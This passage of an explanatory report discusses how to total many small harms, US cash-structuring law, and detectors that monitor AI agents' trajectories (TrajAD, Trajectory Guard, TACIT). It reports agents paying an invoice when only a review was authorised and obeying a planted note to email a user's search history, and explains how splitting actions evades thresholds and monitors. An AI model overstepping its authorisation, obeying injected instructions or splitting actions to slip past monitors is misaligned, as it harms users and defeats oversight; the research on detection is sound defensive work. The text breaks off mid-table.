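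Even when everyone agrees that a threshold exists, the chance of crossing it may be tiny. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, describes Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts each month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. He will print 25,000 the next month only if he sells more than 18,000. Reasoning like Kagan's would give each buyer a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing 5,000 extra shirts, for an expected effect of one shirt. But a purchase matters only if sales total exactly 18,001, and Richard's sales have never come close. If they follow a bell curve around 15,000 with a standard deviation of 500, the chance is about 1 in 80 billion, and the expected effect of buying a shirt is less than a ten-millionth of a shirt.

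The unsold shirts act as a buffer, and Budolfson argues that real supply chains have many such buffers. A supermarket throws some meat away whatever any one customer does, and ranchers decide how many cattle to raise mainly by what they can afford to feed. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) recounts that Nefsky has since used the same point in a survey of the debate. The objection shows that the average effect of many acts can be a poor guide to the expected effect of one more. It doesn't show that the buyers together have no effect, since Richard would presumably stop printing if nobody bought his shirts.

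It therefore matters a great deal how close the system is to its limit, which is an empirical question. A developer who knew that GitHub had ten times the capacity it needed could have ignored the effect of one extra code change. In mid-August, with traffic at a new peak, that would have been a mistake. Developers couldn't see how much spare capacity GitHub had, so Kagan's average was probably a reasonable default for them. GitHub's engineers could estimate it better. The billing company can't use this uncertainty as an excuse, because a wrong invoice directly harms the customer who pays it.

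### Radiation doses and minutes of travel

In two practical fields, experts have had to settle how to add trivial effects, and they have come to different answers.

In radiation protection, the *collective dose* is the sum of the doses that everyone in a population receives, measured in sieverts. A common rule of thumb is that each sievert raises a person's risk of fatal cancer by about 5 percentage points. Suppose 10 million people each receive 0.01 millisieverts, about as much as a person gets from natural sources in a day and a half. Their collective dose is 100 sieverts, which implies about five deaths. The calculation gives the same number for a thousand people who each receive 100 millisieverts, because their collective dose is also 100 sieverts.

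The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose recommendations underlie most national rules, advises against the first of these calculations. In Publication 103, from 2007, it says it is unreasonable to compute cancer deaths from trivial doses to large populations. The rule of thumb is based largely on data from people who received much higher doses, above all the survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan. Below about 100 millisieverts, researchers have trouble telling any extra cancers from the many that occur anyway, so nobody knows whether the figure of five deaths is right.

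The opposing argument is that zero is also a guess. When setting safety rules, the Commission itself assumes that risk is proportional to dose, even at very low doses. If that is true, each of the 10 million people has a 1 in 2 million risk of dying, and five of them can be expected to die. Parfit considered engineers who ignore every one-in-a-million risk in a nuclear reactor. He pointed out that with enough components and enough days, there would fairly soon be a catastrophe.

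The Commission doesn't dismiss tiny harms, which makes its position easier to defend. It still uses collective dose to compare ways of protecting people, and it recommends stating the range of doses involved so that a total doesn't mix large doses with minute ones. It objects to treating a doubtful harm as a known one. That reasoning would apply to the minor overselling in Transluce's transcripts, where it is often unclear whether the user lost anything. It doesn't excuse the billing company, whose customers have certainly lost money.

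Transport planners face a similar question about time, where the harm or benefit is certain. A new junction may save a million drivers one minute each. That is about 16,700 hours in total, the same as saving 50,000 drivers 20 minutes each. Such savings often make up a large part of the case for building a road, but economists disagree about whether many small savings are worth as much as fewer large ones with the same total.

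Those who would give short time savings less value per minute argue that people can do little with one minute. Survey evidence supports them. British drivers' answers to a 1994 survey by the consultancies Accent and Hague Consulting Group implied that savings of less than five minutes were worth almost nothing. A 1977 American highway manual had already valued each minute much less in savings of under five minutes than in savings of over 15.

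The main argument against this is that it is inconsistent. If planners cut a journey by 20 minutes in 20 one-minute stages and give each stage no value, the whole improvement counts as worthless. The survey answers may also reflect the survey format more than the value people place on time, since people choosing between imaginary journeys may overlook a small difference. Peter Mackie and colleagues, who reanalysed the British data in 2003, recommended using the same value per minute for savings of any size. The US Department of Transportation's guidance does the same.

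Another argument closely resembles Kagan's. Suppose a driver is heading to a station where trains leave every 30 minutes. Arriving a minute earlier usually means waiting a minute longer, but one time in 30 it means catching the previous train and saving half an hour, so the expected saving is one minute. Budolfson's objection applies here too, because a driver who always arrives ten minutes early for a particular train would only wait longer. The average is most reliable across a large and varied population, which is what planners usually deal with. Parfit also applied the plain sum to traffic. A commuter who drives instead of taking the bus might delay 1,000 others by two seconds each, and Parfit thought it a mistake to ignore these delays just because each one is trivial.

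### Three ways to total the billing agent's errors

The most obvious method is to add up all the harm, counting every dollar the same. A second method ignores every harm below a cut-off and adds up the rest. A third makes the total rise faster than the number of errors. If it rises with the square of that number, for example, twice as many errors count as four times the harm. For the billing agent, suppose that every error is $1.20, that the cut-off is $5 per invoice, and that the squared total equals the plain sum before the update.

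| Way of totalling | Before the update | After the update | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | $60,000 a month | $90,000 a month | +50% |
| Ignore errors under $5 | $0 | $0 | none |
| Rise with the square | $60,000 a month | $135,000 a month | +125% |

A plain sum suits losses of money and, for the reasons the transport economists give, usually losses of time. Both kinds of loss are close to what Parfit called "purely additive", meaning that each further act does as much harm as the last. A plain sum also gives the same total no matter who adds up the errors or how they group them.

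A cut-off lacks this property. A $5 limit applied to each invoice excludes all the harm. If the errors fall at random, a $5 limit on each customer's losses over a year still excludes nearly all of it, because only about three customers in 5 million would be overcharged the five times needed to exceed the limit. But if the agent overcharges the same 75,000 customers every month, each loses $14.40 a year, and the whole $1.08 million counts. A company that wanted a small total would apply the cut-off per invoice. A fraudster who knew the cut-off could also keep each theft below it.

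A minimum size for counting harms is still useful in some cases. It suits harms that may not exist at all, like the effects of very low doses of radiation, and it saves work where recording a harm would be a greater burden than the harm itself. Courts and incident frameworks often set minimums partly for that reason. A minimum can also keep many trivial complaints from outweighing a grave one. Munoz Darde, in *The Distribution of Numbers*, discusses a case in which engineers would have to interrupt a broadcast watched by 100 million people to spare one man, Jones, an hour of severe pain. Most people would interrupt it, however large the viewers' small losses are in total.

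But she follows it with a case that supports the opposite view. A society could move all its spending on education, arts and humanities to medical research and so cure a disease that kills one teenager in 100 million. Few people would accept this, although each person would lose much less than a teenager with the disease. So the example of Jones supports, at most, giving priority to severe harms when they conflict with small ones. If the company can repair only one fault this month, it should perhaps choose one that wrongly cuts off ten customers' heating over one that takes $90,000 in small sums, but that is no reason to record the $90,000 as zero.

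A total that rises faster than the number of errors suits harms that strain a shared limit, such as the capacity of the billing company's helpline. If all 75,000 overcharged customers spent ten minutes disputing the charge, they would lose 12,500 hours a month, compared with about 8,300 before the update. Suppose each dispute also takes ten minutes of an employee's time, and the helpline has 10,000 hours available a month. It could handle every call before the update, but afterwards it falls 2,500 hours further behind each month, and customers with unrelated problems have to wait as well. A total of this kind may also suit the accumulation of personal information.

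But the square may be the wrong rule, and it can badly overstate the harm. Some totals rise more slowly than the number of acts. Parfit imagined altruists pouring pints of water into a cart for thirsty men. Each pint helps until the cart is full, and any more runs down a drain. The harm from emailing someone may similarly level off once that person has stopped reading messages from strangers. Unless there is evidence of a limit or an interaction, simply adding up the harms is the safer starting point.

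The total also depends on whether it includes the time customers spend on disputes. At the reviewer's wage of $36 an hour, a ten-minute dispute takes $6 worth of time, five times the overcharge. If everyone complained, customers would spend $450,000 worth of time to recover $90,000. If one in ten did, the company would refund $9,000, but customers' combined loss would rise from $90,000 to $126,000 ($81,000 in unrefunded charges and $45,000 in time). It makes sense for most people to let the $1.20 go, so a low number of complaints is poor evidence that little has gone wrong.

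### Poor customers and repeated losses

Most economists think a dollar matters more to people who have less, but a plain sum of dollar losses doesn't reflect this. The British Treasury's guidance on evaluating public spending includes a formula that multiplies a person's losses by the ratio of the typical income to their own, raised to the power of 1.3. For a customer with half the typical income, the multiplier is 2 to the power of 1.3, or about 2.5, so a $1.20 overcharge counts as roughly $3. If the faulty update mostly affects a discount for low-income households, the weighted total could be more than twice the unweighted one. The exponent is an estimate, so a careful company would also publish the unweighted total.

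A small loss can also push a poor customer over a threshold. Suppose that one overcharge in 1,000 overdraws someone's bank account and leads to a $35 fee. That would be 75 fees a month, or $2,625. The fees add only 3% to the total loss, but those 75 customers each lose about thirty times as much as the others. Kagan's reasoning applies here to the victims' losses. The company can't tell which customers are close to zero, so every $1.20 error carries an expected 3.5 cents in fees. A $5 cut-off applied to the billing errors would leave out the customers who were charged these fees.

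Repetition matters for similar reasons. If the agent misreads one kind of discount, it will probably overcharge the same customers every month. The total for the year is $1.08 million whether these 75,000 people lose $14.40 each or about 830,000 people lose a dollar or two. But repeated losses use up whatever spare money a household has, and a person who has to check every bill also loses some peace of mind, which the total leaves out. Repeated victims do, however, have more reason to complain. If ten minutes of a customer's time is worth $6, it makes sense to spend them complaining about $14.40 but not about $1.20, provided the customer can see that the twelve charges have the same cause.

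## Deciding which actions belong together: the law on split transactions

Regulators, like the customer with twelve small overcharges, must decide which events belong together. Many use an *aggregation rule*, which adds separate events together before comparing them with a threshold. Such a rule needs a total, a time window and a *linking test*, meaning a feature the events must share, such as the same person or scheme. American law on cash transactions shows how much these choices matter, because people have for decades split payments to stay below its threshold.

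### Adding up cash

Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Treasury. If a bank considered each transaction separately, it would not report a customer who deposits $6,000 in the morning and $5,000 in the afternoon. The federal aggregation rule (eCFR, *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*) therefore requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are "by or on behalf of any person" and that they total more than $10,000 in or out during one business day. The bank must include transactions at all its branches in the country and count weekend deposits as if they had arrived on the next business day.

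The customer's reasons are irrelevant, so someone who makes two deposits because the first bag was full appears in the same kind of report as someone who makes two hoping to avoid a report.

The words "on behalf of" cover a customer who sends three friends to the bank, if the bank knows whose money it is. Companies are harder to link. FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes office, considered a man who owned three incorporated businesses and regularly used one company's account to pay the others' expenses. Banks may normally presume that separately incorporated businesses are separate persons, but must add their transactions together if they find that the businesses do not operate independently.

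Because of its one-day window, the aggregation rule does not combine deposits made on different days. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg imagined a small business owner who brings $9,500 in cash to the bank twice a week. Those deposits would total nearly $1 million a year, but the rule would never require a report.

### Ratzlaf and the purpose of splitting

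Congress had tried to close this gap in 1986 by making it a crime to split a transaction into smaller ones to avoid a reporting threshold, which is called *structuring*. The offence, in section 5324 of title 31 of the US Code, covers splitting over any number of days, but only if the person did it to evade the report.

In October 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a $160,000 debt playing blackjack at a casino in Reno, Nevada. A week later he came back with $100,000 in cash. The staff said they had to report any cash payment above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's cheque without a report. They lent him a limousine and an employee to take him round the local banks. The banks also had to report large cash transactions, so Ratzlaf bought cheques for $9,500 each from one bank after another and used them to pay off $76,000 of the debt. The government never suggested that the cash came from a crime.

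A jury convicted him. Ratzlaf admitted that he had meant to avoid the reports but argued that he had not known it was illegal to split the money. The Supreme Court sided with him by five votes to four. Section 5324 already required a purpose of evading the report, and a separate section set penalties for anyone "willfully violating" it. The majority reasoned that "willfully" would add nothing if it meant only having that purpose, so prosecutors also had to prove that Ratzlaf knew structuring was unlawful.

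Ginsburg denied that structuring is so obviously wicked that everyone must know it is a crime. A business owner might do it to avoid a tax audit, and someone else might fear that a bank's report would attract burglars. She also quoted an 1873 opinion in which the Court said it was not fraud for a man to pay a $20 debt with two $10 cheques to escape a two-cent stamp duty. In dissent, Justice Harry Blackmun replied that anyone who splits a payment to avoid a bank's report must already know that the law regulates large cash transactions, and can hardly claim to have had no warning.

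Later in 1994 Congress sided with the dissent by removing structuring from the section that contained "willfully" and giving it its own penalty clause. The clause, as reproduced in FindLaw's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, allows up to five years in prison and contains no wilfulness requirement. Prosecutors must still prove that the person knew about the bank's duty to report and meant to prevent the report, but they no longer have to prove that the person knew structuring was a crime. Ginsburg's business owner would therefore be guilty today, even if all the money came from honest sales.

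The aggregation rule and the structuring offence complement each other. A clerk or a computer program can apply the aggregation rule, because it requires only names, dates and amounts, but anyone who knows the time window can avoid the rule by waiting until the next day. The structuring offence has no such window, but applying it requires finding out what the person intended. One American rule combines the two approaches. A person who carries more than $10,000 across the border "at one time" must report it. The definition of that phrase in eCFR includes everything carried on one calendar day, and extends the window to "one or more days" if the purpose was to evade the report.

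### Reporting on suspicion

A bank can rarely prove what a customer intends, so the law also requires reports based on suspicion. According to the law firm Davis Polk (2025), a bank must file a suspicious-activity report on transactions that total $5,000 or more if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that someone designed them to evade the reporting rules. This duty applies even when the transactions are spread over more than one day. After a few weeks of $9,500 deposits, a bank may well have reason to suspect the business owner. It can then report the pattern and leave investigators to determine the purpose.

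Another law firm, Norton Rose Fulbright, explains that under official guidance from October 2025, a deposit near $10,000 is not suspicious in itself, but banks should still watch for cash split across days or institutions. If suspicious activity continues, a bank may file a new report for each further 90 days, though this schedule is optional, according to the regulator of American credit unions, NCUA (2025).

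A government could avoid much of this work by lowering the threshold until small transactions count on their own. In March 2025 FinCEN ordered money transfer and currency exchange businesses in seven counties near the Mexican border to report all cash transactions over $200, and it later raised the threshold to $1,000. The Identity Project's *9th Circuit upholds injunction against cash transaction reporting order* (2026), from a group that campaigns against identity checks, reports that an appeals court voted two to one in a California case to keep a block on the order in place. The court ruled this way partly because FinCEN had failed to consider that the cost of compliance would probably force some of the businesses to close. The government's appeal in a parallel Texas case was still pending in September 2026. For the billing agent, a threshold low enough to make one error reportable would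 produce tens of thousands of reports a month, all with the same few causes.

The main threshold, by contrast, is under pressure to rise. It has stayed at $10,000 for more than half a century, while inflation has cut its value by almost nine-tenths. A bill described by the Senate Banking Committee (2025) would raise it to $30,000. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that his department was working on higher limits that would depend on how long a bank had known the customer. A higher limit saves banks paperwork but leaves more room for splitting transactions, which makes it more important to link related ones well.

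### Other linking tests

About the narrowest test in use groups transactions by the same person on the same day. An American business that receives cash, such as a car dealer, must add up instalments paid on a single purchase within a year. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) also requires it to add up "two or more related transactions".

European law is vaguer. Under the EU's current money-laundering directive, many businesses must check the identity of an occasional customer who makes a transaction of €15,000 or more, whether in one operation or in several that "appear to be linked". A regulation adopted in 2024 will replace this rule on 10 July 2027 and lower the threshold to €10,000. It defines linked transactions as those with identical or similar origin, destination and purpose, or other relevant characteristics, over a specific period. The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority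 must draft more detailed criteria.

This wording makes the rule harder to evade, because a customer can't just wait until midnight. It could also link too many actions if a regulator borrowed it for AI agents. All 5 million of the billing company's invoices, including the correct ones, have the same origin and purpose. The promotional emails that Sloan described also have similar purposes and destinations, but they come from unrelated people. Their total is a fair measure of the burden on the recipients, though no sender could reasonably be expected to report it.

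Theft law groups separate thefts together when they belong to one plan. In many American states, theft becomes a more serious crime above a certain value, so without this rule a thief could avoid the more serious charge by stealing small amounts many times. The Model Penal Code, a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many states have drawn on, allows prosecutors to add up the amounts from thefts committed under "one scheme or course of conduct", whether from one victim or several. California's Supreme Court had reached a similar result in 1961 in *People v. Bailey*, where a woman had obtained a series of welfare payments through a false statement. Each payment was too small for grand theft, but the court treated them as a single grand theft because they came from one intention and one plan.

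This test suits the card fraud that the FTC halted, because the charges all belonged to one scheme. A rule that added up charges by merchant wouldn't work there, because the merchants were fake. The test doesn't suit the billing agent, since nobody planned the overcharges.

The main US statute on computer crime, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, adds up losses over time. Losses of at least $5,000 within a year make certain offences more serious and are usually required before victims can sue. A federal appeals court held in 2004, in *Creative Computing v. Getloaded.com*, that these losses need not come from a single intrusion. Prosecutors, unlike private plaintiffs, may also include losses from a "related course of conduct" that affects other computers. Suppose an intruder breaks into 1,000 people's computers and each person spends $6 worth of time dealing with it. The statute counts the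 reasonable cost of responding as a loss, so prosecutors who could show that the intrusions were related could count $6,000 in losses and pass the threshold. They can also avoid valuing the losses if they show damage to ten or more computers within a year, which is enough on its own.

| Rule | What the events must share | Time window | Amount | Must someone have intended to avoid a report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
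| US cash report | Same person, or on that person's behalf | One business day | More than $10,000 | No |
| US structuring offence | Purpose of evading a report | None fixed | No separate minimum | Yes |
| EU identity checks from July 2027 | Similar origin, destination and purpose, or other relevant features | "Specific period" | €10,000 | No |
| Model Penal Code on theft | One scheme or course of conduct | None fixed | Limit for the more serious crime | No, but theft itself requires intent |
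| US computer-fraud statute | For prosecutors, a related course of conduct | One year | $5,000 | No, but the intrusion itself must be at least knowing |

None of these tests is best for every purpose. A theft prosecutor must show a connection that justifies a heavier sentence, while a bank employee must decide by the end of the day whether to fill in a form. Some incident-reporting rules link events by root cause, and insurers argue over similar wording when deciding whether many claims count as one.

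### The seizures of small businesses' accounts

Linking events on weak evidence can itself do serious harm. In 2012 the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) seized about $63,000 from Randy Sowers, a Maryland dairy farmer who had been depositing cash from his sales in amounts below $10,000, although no one accused him of selling anything illegal. Sowers gave up $29,500 to settle the case, and the government did not return that money until 2016.

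The IRS could do this through *civil forfeiture*, which lets the government take property connected with an offence without convicting the owner. A judge would issue a warrant if the records gave probable cause to believe that somebody had structured deposits. Agencies also had a financial reason to see a pattern, since those that took part in an investigation could ask for up to 80% of the proceeds.

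*Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, examined how common such cases were. The auditors randomly sampled 306 of the 431 investigations in fiscal years 2012 to 2014 that had led to civil seizures mainly for structuring. They dropped five that did not fit and could not determine the source of the money in another 23. In 252 of the remaining 278 cases, or 91%, they found no evidence that the money came from a crime or that the owner had used it for one. The IRS had established tax violations in only 21 of those 252. In the other 231, the government kept $17.1 million, an average of about $74,000 per case.

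The evidence in most of these cases was a pattern in bank records. The auditors obtained warrant applications or similar documents for 235 investigations. Of these, 89% listed transactions between $9,000 and $10,000, and 86% listed transactions on consecutive days. But 29% included transactions above $10,000, which is odd for someone trying to avoid reports. In 37%, banks had already added up same-day transactions and reported them, generally without the depositor's knowledge, so the aggregation rule had worked as intended.

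Investigators usually asked owners for an explanation too late for a judge to consider it before signing the warrant. Of the 229 owner interviews the auditors reviewed, 210 took place after the seizure. In 54 of the cases, owners gave reasonable explanations that the auditors thought the IRS should have considered, such as insurance policies that limited how much cash they could handle. In 43 of those, the auditors found no evidence that the IRS had considered the explanation.

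Many of these owners had probably still committed structuring as Congress redefined it after *Ratzlaf*. In 141 of the 229 interviews, the owner knew that large cash transactions required some kind of form and admitted to deliberately staying below $10,000. In its defence, the IRS told TIGTA that the law did not require the money to come from an illegal source. But the seizure programme's stated aim was to disrupt criminal enterprises, and the deposits were a poor linking test for that aim because shopkeepers and drug dealers can produce the same pattern. The audit covered only cases that had ended in a seizure, so we can't use it to estimate what share of all businesses with such deposits were structuring.

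The IRS had changed its policy in October 2014, the same month that the *New York Times* published an article about the seizures. It said it would stop seizing lawfully earned money for structuring alone, except in exceptional circumstances. It later wrote to about 1,860 owners that they could ask for their money back. Four days after the audit appeared, members of Congress from both parties reintroduced the RESPECT Act, a bill to put similar limits into law (Money Laundering News, 2017). Congress enacted a version of it in the Taxpayer First Act of 2019. Structuring lawful money is still an offence, but the IRS may now seize property for structuring only if the money came from an illegal source or the owner was hiding some other crime. An owner who asks for a court hearing must get one promptly.

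A test for linking events can therefore safely be looser when linking them by mistake does less harm. If a bank mistakenly adds two deposits together, the Treasury receives an unnecessary form, whereas a business may be unable to pay its suppliers if an investigator mistakenly treats twenty deposits as a plot. A company could reasonably open an investigation because many invoices were wrong in a similar way, but a regulator should want better evidence that the errors share a cause before fining the company for them.

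### Linking the billing agent's errors

Suppose that a regulator requires a report whenever linked overcharges exceed $10,000 in a month. The billing company runs 1,000 copies of its agent, which share the work equally, so each copy issues 5,000 invoices a month and gets 75 of them wrong. After the update, the linking tests give these totals:

| Linking test | Linked loss | Report? | What the logs must record |
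|---|---|---|---|
| Same customer, same day | $1.20 | No | Customer and date |
| Same agent copy | $90 a month | No | A lasting identifier for each copy |
| Same billing system | $90,000 a month | Yes | Which system each copy belongs to, and who operates it |
| Same faulty update | $30,000 a month | Yes | Model version behind each invoice, and the error rate before the update |

For every test, the company must also record enough to work out the correct price. Otherwise the logs show only what the customer paid.

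Copying the American cash rule word for word would produce either the smallest total or one of the largest, depending on who counts as the "person". If it is the customer, each loss is counted separately. If it is the agent, the result depends on an engineering decision unrelated to harm. A company that started a fresh copy for every session of 100 invoices would run 50,000 copies a month, and the average loss linked to each copy would fall from $90 to $1.80. A better reading relies on the words "on behalf of". All the copies act for one company, just as the friends at the bank act for one customer, so their losses would be added together, for a total of $90,000.

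If the company divided its invoices equally among ten subsidiaries, each would have $9,000 of overcharges a month and none would have to report, so corporate structure could still prevent a report. FinCEN's approach to commonly owned businesses suggests adding the subsidiaries' overcharges together if they do not operate independently in practice. A shared billing system would be strong evidence that they do not. The logs would then need to identify that system as well as the subsidiary named on the invoice.

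The time window matters as much as the linking test. The whole system's overcharges come to $3,000 a day if spread evenly over a 30-day month, so a one-day window like the banks' would never lead to a report. If the count ran from the day of the update, the system's total overcharges would pass $10,000 on the fourth day, and those from the update's extra errors alone would pass it on the eleventh. These dates reflect when the losses occur, but the company may not discover them until much later.

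Linking by the faulty update gives a smaller total than linking by the system, because it leaves out the $60,000 of errors the agent was already making each month. The smaller total is the right one for judging what the update did, but it may be impossible to say which customers lost the $30,000. If the update made the agent misread one kind of discount, engineers can search for invoices with that mistake. If it made the agent slightly worse at everything, they can only compare the number of errors before and after, because nothing on an invoice shows whether its error is one of the old 50,000 or the new 25,000. The company would then know how much extra money it had taken but not from whom, and could only be sure of repaying those customers by refunding all 75,000.

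This test also requires someone to have found the fault, whereas the company can add up errors by billing system from the first day without knowing their cause. A test based on a scheme would require other records, especially the instructions that people gave the agent, which are the best evidence of a plan.

### Where agents differ from bank customers

Unlike Ratzlaf, the billing agent isn't trying to stay below a limit. On the evidence so far, most other agents aren't either, so a ban on evasion wouldn't cover these agents' errors. An aggregation rule would, because it applies regardless of intent. It would also add together any actions that an agent did split up to stay below a limit, and an anti-evasion rule could deal separately with any person or company that had intended the split.

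Cash is also unusually easy to add up, because a teller counts each deposit as it arrives. To total the billing errors, somebody has to check invoices against the correct prices, and oversold work or unwanted emails may have no agreed amount to record.

The billing company would also be reporting on itself, whereas a bank reports on its customers. American banks have to add transactions together only if they have "knowledge" that the transactions belong to the same person. Under that condition, the billing company would benefit from never comparing its invoices. The casino version of the rule, set out in CustomsMobile's *§ 1021.313 Aggregation*, says more explicitly that knowledge includes anything employees learn from examining the casino's books, records and logs. Even that wording would not help if nobody at the billing company opened the logs, so a rule for agents would have to require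 the company to examine them.

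## Finding faults within one agent's task

The simplest way to examine an agent's actions is one at a time, as the agent takes them. A filter between the agent and its tools checks each request and blocks any that looks dangerous, such as a command to delete a database. *AgentTrust* (2026) reports that most commercial safety filters work this way, and describes a filter that also checks for seven known dangerous sequences of actions.

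A filter like this misses faults that lie in how the steps fit together. *Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile an invoice. The agent pays it, with the right vendor and amount. The payment request looks fine by itself, but the user had authorised only a review. To detect the mistake, a detector has to read the payment together with the user's request.

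Repetition is another fault of this kind. Looking up a customer's record is harmless, but an agent that looks up the same record forty times in a row is probably stuck. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) calls this a group anomaly, a set of related data points that is abnormal as a whole even though each point may be normal. People have also deliberately split a cyberattack into tasks that each looked harmless.

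### Recall, precision and F1

Three measures come up throughout this research. *Recall* is another name for sensitivity, the share of faulty trajectories that a detector flags. *Precision* is the share of its flags that are correct. The *F1 score* combines the two and runs from 0 to 1:

**F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)**

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, but a useless detector can still get a respectable score. If half of the trajectories in a test are faulty, a detector that flags every trajectory has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67.

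*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can recognise a bad plan from steps that each look acceptable, and scores them with F1. In one of its 1,000 invented trajectories, an agent handling PhD admissions publishes the criteria, revises their weights and discusses which applicants suit which professors. Together these steps prepare the way for admitting candidates chosen in advance. The trajectory stops before anything openly wrong happens, and the model being tested has to predict the outcome.

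Human readers scored 0.91, although the researchers had excluded annotators who did very badly. Three versions of Qwen3Guard, a model built to recognise unsafe content, scored between 0.18 and 0.26. Some general-purpose models scored above 0.8, so the steps contain usable evidence. Two of the smallest scored almost exactly 0.67, which suggests they flagged nearly everything.

### TrajAD: returning to the faulty step

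A detector that reads the whole trajectory can also look for the step where the agent went wrong. *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector of the same name that checks an agent's work at regular intervals. If it finds a fault, it halts the agent and identifies the faulty step, so that the agent can return to the point just before that step and try again.

To train it, the researchers needed trajectories with marked faults, so they made their own. They started with about 34,000 sound trajectories from a public collection that covers reasoning, mathematics, programming, web browsing and tasks in simulated physical environments. A language model inserted a fault at a chosen step and wrote the rest as if the agent had carried on. In some cases, the agent reasons badly or uses the wrong tool, and the task fails. In others, it succeeds but wastes steps, for instance by looping.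 In still others, it continues when the task is impossible or already finished. The researchers paired each faulty trajectory with its original, which gave 63,484 examples. Human reviewers checked 500 of them and agreed with the marked location in 94.5% of cases.

The researchers used these examples to train Qwen3-4B, a small language model, and held back a tenth for testing. The trained model, TrajAD, had a precision of 82.9% and a recall of 82.5%. Its macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for faulty and sound trajectories, was 81.8%, compared with 70.4% for Qwen3-4B without this training. The paper gives no running time.

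Finding the faulty step was much harder. TrajAD identified the right step and gave a recognisable description of the fault 53.8% of the time, compared with less than 10% for the untrained models. The researchers required a description because models often guessed the right step number without finding the fault. When trained without any of the simulated physical tasks, TrajAD still detected faults in those tasks well, but its score for locating the faults fell to 38.3%.

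Correctly locating a fault doesn't always help, because some actions, such as sending an invoice, can't be undone the way a change to a file can. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents and found that faults mostly entered early, so returning to a recent saved state would have repaired few of them. Some failures have no faulty step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed 596 failed runs by a simulated customer-service agent. They found an action that made the goal unreachable in only 66 of those runs. In the others, the agent had given up while it could still have succeeded.

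### Trajectory Guard: comparing a plan with its task

TrajAD is a language model, so using it to check every task is slow. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) introduces a much smaller network that checks an agent's list of steps in two ways.

One check is whether the plan is well formed. The network, a recurrent autoencoder, reads the steps in order, compresses them into a summary of 128 numbers, and then rebuilds the steps from that summary. It is called "recurrent" because it updates the summary after each step. It is trained only on good plans, so it should rebuild those accurately and make larger errors on plans with a strange order or combination of steps.

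The other check is whether the plan suits the task. The system also turns the task description into 128 numbers. Training moves these close to the summary of the matching plan and away from the summaries of other plans. A large distance between the task's numbers and the plan's summary therefore suggests that the agent is doing something the user didn't ask for.

Advani trained the system on 5,752 good plans, some from business settings such as banking and telecoms and some made up of ordinary tool calls. For testing, GPT-5 inserted one to three wrong steps into plans that the system had not seen. In one altered plan, an agent that should be changing a family's phone contracts also searches for new apps to download. On 1,000 good plans and 836 altered ones, precision was 0.94, recall 0.91 and F1 0.92. An earlier attempt averaged the steps and looked for unusual averages. It reached only 0.69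 because one bad step among several good ones hardly changes an average.

The system also flagged 86% of 3,802 faulty trajectories from a security test and 92% of 184 failure logs from teams of agents. Neither collection contains any normal trajectories, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100% on both.

Each check takes 32 milliseconds, compared with more than half a second for the language models that Advani tested as judges. The best of those models was slightly more accurate, with an F1 of 0.95. Trajectory Guard's F1 falls as plans get longer, from 0.96 for plans of two to five steps to 0.87 for those with more than ten. A billing session with 100 invoices would have far more than ten steps.

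### TACIT: reading a model's internal states

Jiao and Anderson's detector, TACIT, came from a puzzle about *guard models*, which are language models trained to label content as safe or unsafe. They assembled 180 pairs of trajectories, each pair with the same messages and final action. In one pair, the agent logs in to Twitter with the user's password. The safe version of the tool has fields called "username" and "password", while the unsafe version calls them "u" and "p" without explaining which is which, so the agent could easily put the password in the wrong field.

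Three guard models did no better than chance at telling the unsafe versions from the safe ones. Yet a simple measurement of the guards' *internal states*, the numbers they compute internally, ranked the unsafe version as riskier in up to 94% of pairs. The guards somehow lost this information before they produced a verdict.

TACIT therefore runs the trajectory through an ordinary language model, which the researchers leave unchanged, and reads the model's internal states partway through instead of asking it for a verdict. In the simplest version, a *linear probe* multiplies each number in those states by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a risk score.

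The researchers used 9,487 labelled trajectories from six collections and kept 1,900 for testing. A trajectory counts as unsafe if any step in it is unsafe, such as when the agent leaks private data or obeys an instruction an attacker hid in a document. The simplest probe reached an average macro-F1 of 80.7% and the best version reached 86.2%, while the best guard model scored 62.3%.

TACIT had an advantage in that comparison because it had trained on other examples from the same six collections. When the researchers left each collection out of the training in turn and tested on it, the best version of TACIT scored 65.7% and the best guard 61.1%. TACIT's drop of about 20 points suggests that much of its original lead came from learning what each collection's authors regard as unsafe. Its speed is a clearer advantage. TACIT takes 40 milliseconds because the model never has to write an answer,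 while the two guards the researchers timed took 53 and 215 milliseconds.

TACIT can also score a trajectory before it is complete. In one test, an agent opened a note that told it to email the user's search history to a stranger. The risk score rose from 0.31 to 0.98 when the agent searched for the note, before it had sent anything. But in a case about adjusting a patient's neural implant, the score was already 0.81 after the patient's opening question, before the agent had acted. A company that stopped agents at that point would also stop some that were about to refuse.

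### When faults are rare

These scores come from tests in which faults were common. Half of TrajAD's examples were faulty, as were 46% of the plans in Trajectory Guard's main test and 42% of the trajectories in TACIT's collections. Serious faults seem much rarer in real use. OpenAI's monitor flagged GPT-6 Astra at severity 3 or above in about 1 of every 1,600 tasks.

Suppose that 1 trajectory in 1,000 is faulty, and that a detector has 90% recall and wrongly flags 5% of clean trajectories. Trajectory Guard's published scores imply error rates close to these. Out of 100,000 trajectories:

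| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
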